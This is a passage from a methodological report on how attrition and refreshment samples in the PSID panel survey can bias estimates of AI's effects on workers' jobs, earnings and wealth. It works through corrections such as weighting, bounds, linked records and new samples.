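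Ermisch (2025), in *Addressing Non-ignorable Panel Attrition Using External Population Data*, notes that when dropout is related to an event, researchers need further assumptions to consistently estimate the probability of that event or how other characteristics affect it. For AI, the event would be losing a job and the characteristic would be exposure to AI.

### People who leave because they are doing well

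Dropout can also make AI look worse than it is if the people who gain from it are more likely to leave the panel. In the 1968 data, men with low or high pay were more likely to drop out later than men with middling pay. A programmer whom AI has made much more productive may be working long hours and have no time for a survey, or she may have moved across the country for a better job and changed her phone number.

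Imagine that AI raises the pay of 100 of 1,000 exposed workers by $20,000 a year and cuts the pay of another 100 by the same amount, so that the average effect is zero. If only the winners are hard to keep, with an 85 percent chance of staying in each wave against 95 percent for everyone else, then after five waves the average change is

(44 × $20,000 − 77 × $20,000) / 741 = about −$890.

Researchers would conclude that AI had cost exposed workers nearly $900 a year. If workers who gained and workers who lost were both hard to keep in the panel, the estimated average effect would be right, but only about 13 percent of the remaining workers would have had a large change in pay, instead of 20 percent. The panel would then make AI seem less disruptive than it was, as Fitzgerald and colleagues' finding about unstable earners would lead us to expect.

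### Equal dropout, for different reasons

Researchers often begin by checking whether the two groups they are comparing dropped out at the same rate. This check can miss a large bias, as in the next example, where 10 percent of each group leaves.

| | Exposed workers | Less exposed workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly out of work later | 100 | 50 |
| Number who leave the panel | 100 | 100 |
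| Out of work among those who leave | 50 | 5 |
| Out of work among those who stay | 50 of 900 (5.6 percent) | 45 of 900 (5.0 percent) |

The true gap in unemployment is 5 points, but the panel shows 0.6. Half of the exposed workers who left had lost their jobs, while the less exposed workers who left mostly had jobs and had moved or lost interest. Both groups dropped out at the same rate, so comparing dropout rates would not reveal the problem. The error in the estimated effect is the error for the exposed group minus the error for the other group, so researchers need both groups to have similar reasons for leaving and similar numbers of affected people, which they can rarely check from the panel alone.

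### Employment and earnings

For people who already had a job when AI arrived, the panel will probably understate the harm to employment, since displaced workers are harder to find. For young people the bias could go the other way, because those who find work are more likely to leave home, and the PSID misses new split-off households most. Suppose that in an exposed field 70 of 100 new graduates find jobs and 50 of those 70 move out, while everyone without a job stays with their parents. In a less exposed field, 80 of 100 find jobs and 60 move out. At the PSID's 2023 response rates, 52 percent for new split-offs and 94 percent for established families, the panel would show employment of 61.4 percent in the exposed field and 72.7 percent in the other. Both figures are too low, and the gap between them is 11.3 points instead of 10. Without a correction, AI would appear slightly more harmful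 to new graduates than it was.

Estimates of the effect on earnings combine these errors with differences in pay. If the 100 displaced workers in the earlier example each lose $20,000 a year, the true average loss for all 1,000 is $2,000. With only 6.0 percent of the sample displaced after five waves, the panel would show $1,200. High earners who leave because they are doing well would push the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody knows in advance which group will be larger. The 1968 comparison suggests that more of those who leave will have lost earnings than be doing well, since the men who later dropped out earned a fifth less on average than those who stayed.

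A worker who misses only one wave of the PSID can still distort the estimated path of earnings. If she is laid off in January 2026, misses the 2027 interview and returns in 2029, she will report her earnings for 2027 and 2028. Unless staff ask her about the missing years, the study will have no earnings for 2025 or for 2026, the year she lost her job. If she has found new work by 2027, the data will include her old and new pay but little of the loss in between. Estimates of the immediate effect would be too small, even if estimates of the long-run effect were about right.

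### Wealth

The 1998 explanation fits wealth less well than earnings, because a temporary loss of pay can reduce a family's savings for a long time. A man who is out of work for a year and then returns to his old salary has recovered his earnings. But if his family spent $30,000 of savings that year and can put back $3,000 a year, rebuilding those savings will take ten years. If the family leaves the panel while he is out of work, the panel misses a lasting loss of wealth. Fitzgerald and colleagues concentrated on earnings, marriage and welfare receipt, so their results provide little direct evidence on whether attrition biases estimates of savings.

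The families that leave the panel are also likely to be those with the least savings. After a layoff, a family with savings can keep paying the mortgage and stay at the same address, while one without may have to sell the house or give up a lease. Suppose that half of displaced families have no savings left, and that 85 percent of them remain in the panel from one wave to the next, against 95 percent of the other displaced families. After five waves, only 36 percent of the displaced families still in the panel would have no savings left, instead of 50 percent. Displaced workers would seem to be coping better than they are, because the panel had lost more of the families without savings.

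Person effects would not remove this bias, because the change in a family's savings leads it to leave the panel. Average wealth could be biased in either direction, because a few rich families who stop answering can outweigh everyone else. If optimism about AI had raised the value of their shares, the panel would miss some of the gains.

### Parents and children

Researchers use an elasticity to measure how strongly children's income is related to their parents' income. An elasticity of 0.4 means that if one family's income is 10 percent higher than another's, its children's income is about 4 percent higher on average. Dropout affects this estimate if the chance of leaving the panel depends on the incomes of both generations.

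Schoeni and Wiemers (2015), in *The implications of selective attrition for estimates of intergenerational elasticity*, found that attrition biased PSID estimates of this elasticity. Dropout was particularly high among low-income adults whose parents also had low incomes, and particularly low among high-income adults with high-income parents. As a result, earlier studies overstated how often children of poor families moved up and understated how often children of rich families moved down. The first error was larger, so the true elasticity is higher than PSID estimates had suggested.

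In a simplified example, 60 of 100 people with low-income parents have low incomes themselves and 40 have moved up. Of 100 people with high-income parents, 60 have high incomes and 40 have moved down. The PSID keeps 50 percent of those who stayed poor, 80 percent of those who stayed rich and 70 percent of those who moved up or down.

- Children of poor parents who moved up: 28 of 58, or 48 percent instead of 40.
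- Children of rich parents who moved down: 28 of 76, or 37 percent instead of 40.

Having rich parents raises the chance of a high income by 20 percentage points, from 40 to 60 percent, but in the panel the increase appears to be 15 points, from 48 to 63 percent.

However, *Attrition in Models of Intergenerational Links Using the PSID* (Fitzgerald, 2011), which used the same data, followed a group of PSID children up to 2007 and found that dropout did not significantly affect the correlation between fathers' and sons' earnings, or the similarity between siblings. Both results may be right, since Fitzgerald's concerns fathers' and sons' earnings and the other concerns the whole family's income, which also depends on marriage and a partner's pay. But Fitzgerald found signs of possible bias for men in models that predicted their education and earnings from their background.

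A study that relied on interviews alone would probably understate how much a parent's job loss to AI harms the children. The family would have to stay in the panel through the layoff, and the child would have to keep answering after leaving home. The children who fared worst would be the least likely to keep answering. Comparing siblings would not necessarily correct for this, because a layoff that breaks up a household can remove all of them from the panel at once.

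## How far can weights, bounds and linked records correct for attrition?

Researchers can correct for attrition well when the panel recorded why people left. If a worker lost her job after her last interview, the panel has no record of it, so researchers must either make an assumption about the people who left or use records from outside the panel.

### Weighting by the chance of staying

Inverse probability weighting counts each remaining respondent more heavily the less likely people like them were to remain. Take the earlier example of 1,000 exposed workers, 100 of whom have permanently lost their jobs. After one wave, 85 displaced workers and 855 others still answer, so the panel shows 9.0 percent displaced. Weights of 1/0.85 and 1/0.95 restore the original numbers:

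85 / 0.85 = 100 and 855 / 0.95 = 900, which gives 10 percent.

Weighting works only if the panel recorded the job losses before people left. Suppose all 100 job losses came after the last interview. Everyone's record then shows a job, so the 94 percent who still answer all get the same weight of 1/0.94, and the weighted share who lost jobs is still 9.0 percent. If half of the job losses came before the last interview, weighting would correct half of the error and give 9.5 percent.

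Fitzgerald and colleagues write the weight as

*w* = Pr(A = 0 | *x*) / Pr(A = 0 | *x*, *z*),

which is the average chance of staying among people with the same exposure, divided by the chance among those who also share the same past record. In the example it is 0.94/0.85 = 1.11 for displaced workers and 0.94/0.95 = 0.99 for the others. The estimate is the same as before, but the weights now average 1.

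The past record *z* can include earlier pay and earlier job losses. Weighting on these variables keeps AI's effect on later earnings in the estimate, whereas controlling for layoffs in the regression, like controlling for current occupation, would remove much of it.

Using more of each person's history reduces the potential for bias, but it cannot capture a layoff that nobody could have predicted from the worker's record.

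### How the PSID builds its weights

The PSID supplies weights that its staff adjust for attrition every four years. *Construction and Evaluation of the 2019 Longitudinal Individual and Family Weights*, a technical report (Chang, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021), describes the 2019 procedure. Staff took everyone who had answered in 2015 and estimated each person's chance of answering in 2019, treating deaths separately. They sorted people into ten groups by that chance and divided each person's 2015 weight by the group's average. In a group with an average chance of 80 percent, the weight rises by a factor of 1.25. Using groups keeps the weights from varying too much and reduces the effect of errors in the statistical model.

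The predictors were income, age, sex, region, living in a metropolitan area, thinking of moving, and the sample a person came from. They did not include occupation or job loss, so a layoff could affect a worker's weight mainly through her income. Between 2015 and 2019, people with twice the income of otherwise similar people had about 11 percent higher odds of not responding. A fall in income after a layoff would therefore, if anything, have reduced a worker's weight, whereas the weight should rise if displaced workers are harder to keep in the panel.

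The four-year schedule also means that the weights can miss a recent job loss. The 2019 adjustment used people's answers from 2015, not 2017. If staff keep to the schedule, the 2027 weights will use answers from 2023. A worker who was employed in 2023, reports a layoff in 2025 and drops out before 2027 will then be treated as employed. Researchers can avoid this by estimating their own weights from the 2025 answers, with AI exposure and job loss among the predictors.

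Unequal weights also make estimates less precise. The coefficient of variation of the PSID's individual weights (their standard deviation divided by their average) rose from 0.76 in 2001 to 0.93 in 2019. Chang and colleagues attribute the rise to the repeated attrition adjustments, changes in families and, in 2019, the new immigrant sample. By a common approximation, unequal weights multiply the variance of an estimate by one plus the square of this coefficient:

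- 2001: 1 + 0.76² = 1.58
- 2019: 1 + 0.93² = 1.86

By this measure, 1,000 people in 2019 gave as much information as about 540 equally weighted people, compared with about 630 in 2001. The earlier example of 1,200 young workers assumed a design effect of 1.5. At 1.86, the smallest employment gap the sample could reliably detect rises from 9 points to 10.

### Does the weighted panel match the population?

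*2021 PSID Cross-Sectional Individual Weights* (Chang, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) compares the PSID with the American Community Survey. The table shows each group's percentage of the population in 2021.

| Group | American Community Survey | PSID, longitudinal weights | PSID, cross-sectional weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 15.8 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Aged 65 and over | 16.9 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
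| Black | 14.2 | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Living in the Midwest | 20.7 | 24.6 | 20.7 |

Researchers use the longitudinal weights to follow people over time. These weights are zero for nonsample persons, who made up 27 percent of people in the PSID in 2021. Researchers use the cross-sectional weights, which include everyone, to describe the country in one year. To calculate these, staff first give each family member the family's average weight, so if a sample person with a weight of 60 marries a nonsample person, each gets 30. They then adjust the weights so that the totals match the American Community Survey on age, sex, race, education, region and several other traits. The close match in the last column is therefore by design and is weak evidence that the panel is representative in other ways.

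The longitudinal weights are a better test because staff do not adjust them to outside totals at each wave. With these weights, the PSID had 10 percent too many people aged 18 to 29 in 2007, 3 percent too few in 2015 and 11 percent too few in 2021. The timing fits the fall in response among new split-offs.

Multiplying the weights of the remaining young adults by 15.75/13.95 = 1.13 would correct their number. But if 80 percent of those who answer have jobs and only 60 percent of the missing ones do, the panel would still show 80 percent employed. The cross-sectional adjustment accounts for whether a family's main adults are in the labor force, but the labor force includes people looking for work, so a programmer applying for jobs after a layoff counts the same as one who is still employed.

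Other comparisons are mixed. Sastry and Duffy (2012), in *Assessing Panel Survey Representativeness using Gold-Standard Data*, combined 2007 data on 7,100 children in the PSID with data on about 700,000 in the American Community Survey, and tested how well a statistical model could tell which survey a child came from. They concluded that the PSID covered over 95 percent of the population of children, with "some notable exceptions". Their comparison predates the sharp fall in response rates.

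*An Overview of Data Comparisons between PSID and Other US Household Surveys* (Insolera, Simmert and Johnson, 2021) found that the PSID's income figures followed the same trend as the CPS but were usually a little higher. Wealth matched less well. In 2019, average wealth was $387,625 in the PSID and $659,356 in the Survey of Consumer Finances, largely because the latter includes more rich families and business assets. The medians were $76,000 and $96,800, respectively. Beaule and colleagues cite earlier research showing close agreement on wealth for all but the richest 2 percent, but the gap between the medians suggests that the 2019 difference went beyond the very rich.

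### Modeling why people leave

A selection model tries to correct for reasons the panel did not record. The best-known version for panels comes from the economists Jerry Hausman and David Wise, who published it in 1979. In a common form of the approach, researchers estimate each person's chance of staying, *p*, and then add a term based on it to the regression for the people who stayed:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + *h*(*p*) + error.

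Someone who was very likely to leave the panel but stayed is probably unusual in some unrecorded way, such as having kept a job when similar people lost theirs. The function *h* allows for this.

To estimate *h* credibly, researchers need an instrument, something that affects whether people answer but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. A randomly assigned interview payment would do. Suppose staff offer $80 to 500 exposed workers and $150 to another 500. In the first group 400 people answer, and 360 of them have jobs. In the second group 450 answer, and 395 have jobs. The higher payment brought in 50 more people, of whom only 35 have jobs, which shows that reluctant people are more often out of work. If the 50 who still refuse resemble those 50, the true employment rate is

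(395 + 35) / 500 = 86 percent,

compared with 90 percent among people who answered for $80. The weak point is the extrapolation to people whom no payment persuaded. If none of them had a job, the rate would be 79 percent.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no instrument for attrition that they trusted in the PSID up to 1989. Staff had assigned interviewers and decided how often to call based on families' characteristics, and payments had changed only with inflation and the method of interview. In 2021 the PSID randomly assigned families to web-first or telephone-first interviews, but this is a doubtful instrument because the interview method can also change people's answers.

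Without an instrument, the correction depends on the assumed form of the equations, for example that the unrecorded influences on jobs and on leaving the panel follow a joint normal distribution. Researchers cannot check such assumptions for people who have left, and different assumptions can give different estimates.

### Bounds

Researchers who don't want to make such assumptions can report a range, using the worst-case bounds that the economist Charles Manski developed. For an employment rate, they count every missing person as jobless to get the lower bound and as employed to get the upper bound. To find the lowest possible effect of exposure on employment, they count all the missing exposed workers as jobless and all the missing less exposed workers as employed. To find the highest, they do the reverse.

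Suppose 76 percent of the exposed workers who answer have jobs, compared with 80 percent of the less exposed, a gap of −4 points. If both groups keep a share *s* of their members, the bounds are

*s* × (−4) ± 100 × (1 − *s*) percentage points.

The table assumes that 94 percent of each group stays from one wave to the next and that the gap among those who answer remains the same.

| Waves | Still answering | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
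|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 percent | −9.8 points | +2.2 points |
| 3 | 83 percent | −20.3 | +13.6 |
| 5 | 73 percent | −29.5 | +23.7 |
| 10 | 54 percent | −48.3 | +44.0 |

Even after one wave, the range includes zero effect. After five waves, or ten years of the PSID, it is 53 points wide, without allowing for sampling error.

Researchers can narrow the range by making stronger assumptions. If they assume that the missing people's employment rate is at least 50 percent but no higher than that of similar people who stayed, the range after five waves shrinks to between −10.9 and +4.0 points. This result depends on the 50 percent floor, which researchers cannot confirm from the panel data.

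Average pay is harder to bound because earnings have no natural maximum, so a few missing people with enormous salaries could raise the average without limit. The median is easier to bound because extreme salaries have little effect on it. With 27 percent of people missing, the true median must lie between the 32nd and 68th percentiles of observed earnings.

David Lee, another economist, proposed a narrower method in 2009, which trims the group that kept more of its members. Suppose 1,000 people start in each group, and the exposed group keeps 93 percent per wave while the other keeps 94. After five waves, 696 exposed and 734 less exposed workers still answer, a surplus of 38. At the same employment rates as before, 529 of the exposed and 587 of the less exposed have jobs. Researchers first remove 38 people with jobs from the larger group, and then 38 people without jobs instead:

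- 529/696 − 549/696 = −2.9 points
- 529/696 − 587/696 = −8.3 points

This range is much narrower and excludes zero. But it describes only people who would have kept answering whether or not AI threatened their work, which leaves out anyone who left the panel because of a layoff. The method also assumes that the two groups were comparable at the start and that exposure affects staying in one direction only. The second assumption fails if AI makes some people harder to reach and others easier. In the earlier example, where both groups lost 100 members for different reasons, the method would trim nobody and estimate a gap of 0.6 points when the true gap was 5.

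### Records that continue after the interviews stop

Earnings records can show what happened to people after they left a panel. Researchers normally need members' consent to link the records, so staff have to ask before people leave.

Consent can introduce a bias of its own. After five waves, interviews alone show 6.0 percent of the 1,000 exposed workers as displaced, when the true figure is 10. Suppose that 60 percent of those who later lose their jobs had agreed to linkage, and 75 percent of the others had. The records would show

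60 / (60 + 675) = 8.2 percent.

That is still too low, but the error does not grow with every wave if people have to agree only once.

The PSID asks members for their Medicare number if they qualify for Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. PSID researchers have also written about linked Medicare claims, which record health care but not pay. Fitzgerald and colleagues had no earnings records for PSID members.

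The most thorough comparison of PSID earnings with official records therefore uses records for other people. Moffitt and Zhang (2020), in *Estimating Trends in Male Earnings Volatility*, note that PSID studies had generally found that men's earnings were becoming less stable, while many studies of official records found no change or a decline. One possible explanation was that attrition had distorted the PSID. Moffitt, Bollinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Trends in U.S. Male Earnings Volatility*, compared six sets of data, three from surveys and three from official records, on men aged 25 to 59. They measured each man's change in earnings relative to his average for the two years. For a man whose pay falls from $50,000 to $30,000, this is

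−$20,000 / $40,000 = −50 percent.

Volatility is the variance of these changes. For the CPS, the researchers had linked Social Security earnings records, which also covered men missing from the survey a year later. The missing men had much more volatile earnings than those who stayed, but including them did not change the trend. This is better evidence than weighting alone, because the records show what the missing men actually earned. Weighting for attrition did not change the trends much either, though in the PSID it made the rise in volatility somewhat stronger.

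Moffitt and colleagues found little sign of a long-term trend since the mid-1980s, with a small rise in the PSID. This is encouraging for research on AI, because an error that stays the same cancels out when researchers compare years. It would not cancel out if AI changed who leaves the panel.

Only about 5 percent of the PSID observations showed earnings below $20,000 a year, compared with about 25 percent in the LEHD's wage records. Attrition is probably only part of the reason, since people often forget short jobs and the PSID figures cover only heads of household. Most of the differences in volatility between the data sets disappeared when researchers adjusted them all to match the PSID's distribution of earnings. A displaced worker who lives on short contracts would be among the low earners, the group that the PSID covers worst.

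Among people who remained in the PSID, earnings were missing for 3 to 4 percent, compared with recent rates of about 45 percent in the CPS and 49 percent in the Survey of Income and Program Participation. When men did report their earnings in the CPS, the volatility of those earnings was close to that in their Social Security records.

Besides AI use and family savings, wage records leave out other information that a study of AI needs. Most states do not require employers to report occupation, hours or place of work, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The records also miss self-employment. If a copywriter loses a job paying $13,000 a quarter and earns $9,000 a quarter as a freelancer, her recorded wages fall to zero, although her earnings have fallen by only $4,000 a quarter.

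Adding occupation to these state files would help, but the federal government has little direct authority over them. It could require the change by law, pay states to modernize their systems or offer common standards. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department develop such standards. Employers would still have to match their job titles to official occupation codes, which can be difficult.

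Linked records would probably be most useful combined with weights. Suppose the records of members who consented show that 85 percent of displaced workers kept answering, compared with 95 percent of the others. Researchers could give every displaced worker still in the panel a weight of 1/0.85, including those who had refused linkage, and everyone else 1/0.95. The estimate would return to 10 percent even though the job losses came after the last interview, and researchers would keep the panel's information on families, savings and, if staff had asked about it, AI use. This assumes that people who refused linkage left the panel at the same rates as those who agreed, which neither the panel nor the records can test.

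## What does adding new households repair, and what does it distort?

A panel may recruit new households, known as a refreshment sample, for two purposes. One is to include people the original sample could not have contained, such as later immigrants. The other is to find out how the dropouts have fared, by comparing the remaining members with a new sample of the same population. A sample of recent immigrants can't show what happened to the dropouts, because none of the dropouts were recent immigrants. The PSID has recruited new households to improve its coverage, and researchers who want to check the effects of dropout have had to use other sources.

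### People the 1968 sample could not contain

A woman who moved to the United States in 1985 had no chance of being in the PSID's 1968 sample, and weighting cannot correct for that. Like other nonsample persons, she could take part only while she lived with a sample person.

The PSID first tried to fill this gap in 1990, when it added 2,043 Latino families, including families originally from Mexico, Puerto Rico and Cuba. Their 7,452 members made up more than a quarter of everyone in the study that year. The PSID dropped the new sample after 1995 because the sample left out immigrants from most of the world and because money was short, so researchers can follow those families for only six yearly waves.

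In 1997, the year of the large cut to its low-income sample, the PSID began adding immigrant families from any country who had arrived after 1968. About 500 had joined by 1999, and with their split-offs they numbered 680 in 2023. That sample missed immigrants who arrived after 1997. They made up 7.5 percent of the US population by 2016, so the PSID added another immigrant sample in 2017. It planned to include about 750 households, according to the Institute for Social Research's *Family Dynamics, Fertility, and Investments in Children Across Generations*.

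Published counts of how many joined disagree. The text of the 2023 manual by Beaule and colleagues gives 615 families, but the notes to one of its tables give 452 in 2017 and 53 more in 2019, or 505 in all. The smaller numbers are right. Chang, Nishimura and colleagues (2019), in *Construction and Evaluation of the 2017 Longitudinal Individual and Family Weights*, counted 9,155 families in the 2017 wave outside the new sample, and the wave had 9,607 families in total:

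9,607 − 9,155 = 452.

An earlier edition of the manual, *PSID Main Interview User Manual* (Beaule, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), says that 452 "of the eligible families" gave interviews, so 615 is probably the number that staff found to be eligible. In 2023 the sample had 412 families, including split-offs, a net fall of 18 percent from 505. A researcher who started from 615 would overestimate the loss, putting it at a third.

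The new sample also has a gap in the middle of the age range. To save money, the PSID recruited alongside the Health and Retirement Study, which was looking for people born from 1960 to 1971. Screeners asked the PSID's questions about immigration only in households where nobody was born in those years, so they missed recent immigrants who were then about 45 to 56. Staff tried to reach this group by asking the new members about their parents, adult siblings and adult children, and found 24 families with 75 people. According to Chang and colleagues, these people have an average weight of 92, compared with 28 for members of the older samples. One layoff among them could noticeably change an estimate for immigrants in their fifties.

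Some couples had two chances of selection. If a PSID member had married someone who arrived in 2005, the couple were already in the study, but screeners could also have picked them as an immigrant family. Staff reduced these couples' weights so that they would not count twice. Staff also reclassified the partners who had been nonsample persons as sample persons, so the study will now follow them even after a divorce.

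Immigrants who arrived after 2017 are in the same position as the woman who came in 1985. Chang and colleagues describe them as "not fully covered" in their report on the 2021 weights. The cross-sectional weights match national totals that include these newer families, so earlier immigrants stand in for them. Suppose that of every 100 immigrant workers, 80 came by 2017 and 20 came later, and that 6 percent of the earlier arrivals and 12 percent of the later ones are out of work. The true rate is 7.2 percent, but the weighted panel would show 6 percent. This could matter for research on AI, because firms have so far cut hiring more than they have dismissed staff, and recent arrivals are looking for their first American job or have only recently found one.

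### What a fresh sample can reveal about dropouts

Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) point out in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that researchers cannot tell from a panel alone whether dropout has biased its results. A refreshment sample can provide the outside information they need if its members are drawn at random from the population the panel represents and answer the same questions at the same time as a later wave. In *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples*, Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2001) worked out how much researchers can learn from such a sample.

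Suppose a panel starts with 1,000 people who all have jobs. At the second wave staff reinterview 800 of them, and 5 percent are out of work. A fresh sample of the same population shows 8 percent out of work. Then

- out of work in the whole group: 8 percent of 1,000 = 80 people;
- out of work among the 800 who stayed: 5 percent of 800 = 40 people;
- out of work among the 200 who left: 80 − 40 = 40 people, or 20 percent.

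So the people who left were four times as likely to be out of work as those who stayed. Researchers can also work out that 40 of the 80 people out of work stayed in the panel (50 percent), compared with 760 of the 920 with jobs (83 percent). If they weight each respondent who is out of work by 1/0.50 and each of the others by 1/0.83, the estimated share out of work is the correct 8 percent. Ordinary attrition weights could not make this correction if the layoffs came after the last interview.

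The fresh sample has to cover the same population as the original panel, in this case people who had jobs at the first wave. Interviewers therefore have to ask new recruits whether they were working then. If the sample also included recent graduates who had never found a job, it would show more than 8 percent out of work, and researchers would wrongly attribute the excess to the people who left the panel.

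The subtraction also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 people in the fresh sample, the standard error of the 8 percent is about 0.9 percentage points. Because the leavers are only a fifth of the panel, the standard error of their rate is five times as large, about 4 points, and their true rate could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28 percent. If only 6 percent had left, the standard error would be 14 points. A fresh sample is therefore more useful for estimating the leavers' rate after several waves of losses than after one.

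### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

To study the effects of AI, researchers need the gap in unemployment between exposed and less exposed workers, which is harder to correct than the overall rate. Suppose each group had 500 of the original 1,000 people, and 400 from each stayed. Among those who stayed, 25 exposed and 15 less exposed workers are out of work. The fresh sample implies that 40 of the 200 people who left are also out of work, but its members did not take part in the first wave, so researchers do not know which occupations they held then. The unemployment rate of exposed workers could therefore be anywhere from 6 percentage points lower than that of less exposed workers, if none of the 40 were exposed, to 10 points higher, if all of them were.

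Hirano and colleagues narrow this down with an assumption about dropout that they call additive. In one common version, being out of work reduces a person's chance of staying by the same proportion in both groups. In *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition*, Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have seldom used such methods, largely because they were hard to compute. They propose a simpler procedure called raking. Researchers start with the table of people who stayed, scale the groups up to 500 each, scale the numbers with and without jobs to 920 and 80, and repeat the two scalings until all the totals fit.

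The second row of the table below shows the result. The third row assumes instead that interviewers asked the fresh sample what job they held at the first wave, and that 12 percent of those who had held exposed jobs and 4 percent of the others were now out of work.

| | Exposed, out of work | Less exposed, out of work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stayed | 25 of 400 | 15 of 400 | 2.5 points |
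| Everyone, by raking | about 50 of 500 | about 30 of 500 | 3.9 points |
| Everyone, with earlier jobs known | 60 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 8.0 points |

Raking recovers only part of the gap in this example. Of the 100 exposed workers who left the panel, 35 were out of work, compared with 5 of the 100 less exposed workers who left. Losing a job therefore made people much harder to keep in the panel if they had been in exposed work. That could happen if AI layoffs lead people to move or retrain while other spells out of work are short. A single question about the job each person held in November 2022 would avoid the need for the assumption, though some people may misremember.

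Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated panels of 10,000 people with 5,000 new recruits. People who answered yes at the first wave had twice the odds of answering yes at the second as similar people who had answered no. When the two answers had additive effects on dropout, the refreshment method recovered this ratio, whereas a method that assumed dropout depended only on what the panel had recorded gave 2.3. When dropout depended on the combination of a person's two answers, the refreshment method gave 2.7. They suggest repeating the analysis with several plausible strengths for that combined effect to see whether the conclusions change.

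Franguridi and Kosenkova (2024), in *Closed-form estimation and inference for panels with attrition and refreshment samples*, replace the additive assumption with one that makes the estimates easier to compute. They argue that earlier methods rest on implausible assumptions or are difficult to carry out. If the two assumptions lead to similar estimates for the same panel, researchers can be somewhat more confident in both.

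### When people refuse the fresh sample too

The calculation treats the fresh sample as a random draw, but some of the people interviewers approach will refuse. Suppose they approach 1,000 people, of whom 920 have jobs and 80 do not, and that 50 percent of those with jobs and 30 percent of the others agree to take part. The sample then contains 460 people with jobs and 24 without, so 5 percent are out of work, the same as in the panel. Researchers would conclude that dropout had done no harm, although 20 percent of the leavers are out of work. If people without jobs are instead easier to find at home, and 60 percent of them take part, 9.4 percent of the fresh sample is out of work, and researchers would estimate that 27 percent of the leavers are too.

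The 2017 immigrant sample gives an idea of how much nonresponse to expect. Staff recruited it in three stages.

| Stage | Responded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Household screening with the Health and Retirement Study | 17,006 of 34,347 | 50 percent |
| PSID screening for recent immigrants | 920 of 1,453 | 63 percent |
| PSID interview, in 2017 or 2019 | 501 of 641 | 78 percent |

Multiplying the three rates gives about 25 percent. A new sample of the general population could skip the immigrant screening, but the first stage, which covered all kinds of households, lost half. The existing panel might be more representative than the new sample meant to check it, since the PSID reinterviewed 94 percent of core families in 2023. Chang and colleagues adjusted the immigrant sample's weights for nonresponse at each stage, using census data on the area and interviewers' observations. These can show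 that a household is in a poor neighborhood, but usually not that someone in it has just lost a job.

Researchers can avoid the cost of a fresh sample by using a large existing survey, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did when they compared the PSID with the CPS. The CPS adds a new random group of addresses every month. Deng and colleagues note that the first interviews of each new group in a rotating panel can serve as a refreshment sample for the groups already taking part. This works only if new and experienced respondents would answer the same questions in the same way.

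### Practice changes answers

The eight rotation groups in the CPS are random samples of the same population, so they should show about the same unemployment rate. But people in their early interviews report more unemployment than those in later ones. The economists Alan Krueger, Alexandre Mas and Xiaotong Niu found that this difference, known as rotation group bias, grew sharply after the survey's 1994 redesign, mainly because people were more likely to report looking for work in the earlier interviews.

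One possible cause is panel conditioning, in which taking part in a survey changes how people answer it later. Someone who has learned that saying yes brings ten more questions may say no the next time. But Krueger and colleagues thought rising nonresponse was a more likely reason for the increase in the bias, since it grew only a little among households that answered all eight times. They also found no such bias in Canada's survey, so the bias is not inevitable.

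Panel conditioning would distort the earlier calculation. Suppose 6 percent of the 800 people who stayed are out of work, but the panel shows 5 percent because experienced respondents underreport it. Then 48 of the stayers are out of work instead of 40, and only 32 of the 200 leavers are, or 16 percent instead of 20. A researcher who looked only at the gap between the panel and the fresh sample would attribute all of it to dropout.

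The PSID's two-year gap between interviews probably makes panel conditioning, the effect of earlier interviews on later answers, weaker than in a monthly survey. The kind of question also matters. Marcel Das, Vera Toepoel and Arthur van Soest developed tests in 2011 to separate conditioning from dropout. In two household panels, they found clear conditioning in questions that tested people's knowledge, but not in other questions.

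Questions about AI may test knowledge more than questions about pay do. A bookkeeper asked in 2027 whether her accounting software uses AI might not know, then look it up and say yes in 2029. Measured AI use would rise even though her work had not changed. A panel could measure this effect by asking a random half of its members about AI in one wave and everyone in the next. If the half asked earlier then reported more AI use, the difference would come from the earlier questions.

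### New members have no earlier record

A household that joins in 2027 has no interview from before ChatGPT. With only one interview, it adds nothing to a regression with person effects. A second interview in 2029 can show only what changed since 2027.

Researchers can also put new members in the wrong group if they base AI exposure on the job held at the first interview. A bookkeeper who lost her job to AI in 2025 and was working in a shop when she joined the panel in 2027 would count as a shop worker with low exposure. Asking what job she held in 2022 would correct this.

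The immigrant samples of 1997 and 2017 do not have this problem. Families who joined in 2017 could give interviews in 2017, 2019 and 2021, all before ChatGPT's release, so researchers can include them when comparing pay or employment before and after it.

### A change in mix can look like a trend

The weighted average age of people in the PSID rose from 39.3 in 2013 to 40.2 in 2015 and 40.8 in 2017. It fell to 39.7 in 2019, the first wave in which the immigrants added in 2017 had longitudinal weights. They are probably the main reason for the drop. Staff also adjusted the weights for attrition in 2019, but they had done so in 2015 too, when the average age rose.

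Pay could change in the same way. Suppose that a new group makes up 7.5 percent of workers, the recent immigrants' share of the population in 2016, and earns $15,000 a year less than everyone else. When its members first receive weights, measured average pay falls by

0.075 × $15,000 = $1,125,

although nobody's pay has changed. If the group joined during the years when AI was spreading, a researcher could mistake this for an effect of AI.

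Chang and colleagues suggest using the longitudinal family weight in every wave to estimate trends in family-level data, so that the method stays the same. But the population still changes, because the 2017 immigrants have a longitudinal weight of zero in 2017 and a positive one from 2019. Researchers who compare waves on either side of 2019 should first calculate the trend with the 2017 immigrants excluded from every year, then show how much including them changes it.

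Another mistake is to use new recruits simply to replace the people who left. In the example of the 1,000 workers, the 800 who stayed have 40 people out of work, and 200 recruits from the fresh sample would have 16. Together they show

(40 + 16) / 1,000 = 5.6 percent,

when the true rate is 8 percent. The sample is back to its original size, but most of the bias remains. Deng and colleagues warn against adding recruits in this way while ignoring how the original members dropped out.

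### Using old and new members together

Whom to include depends on the question.

| Question | Whom to include | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How many people are out of work now? | Everyone, old and new | Use weights that match current national totals |
| How much did exposed workers lose after 2022? | People first interviewed by 2021 | Take exposure from the job they held then |
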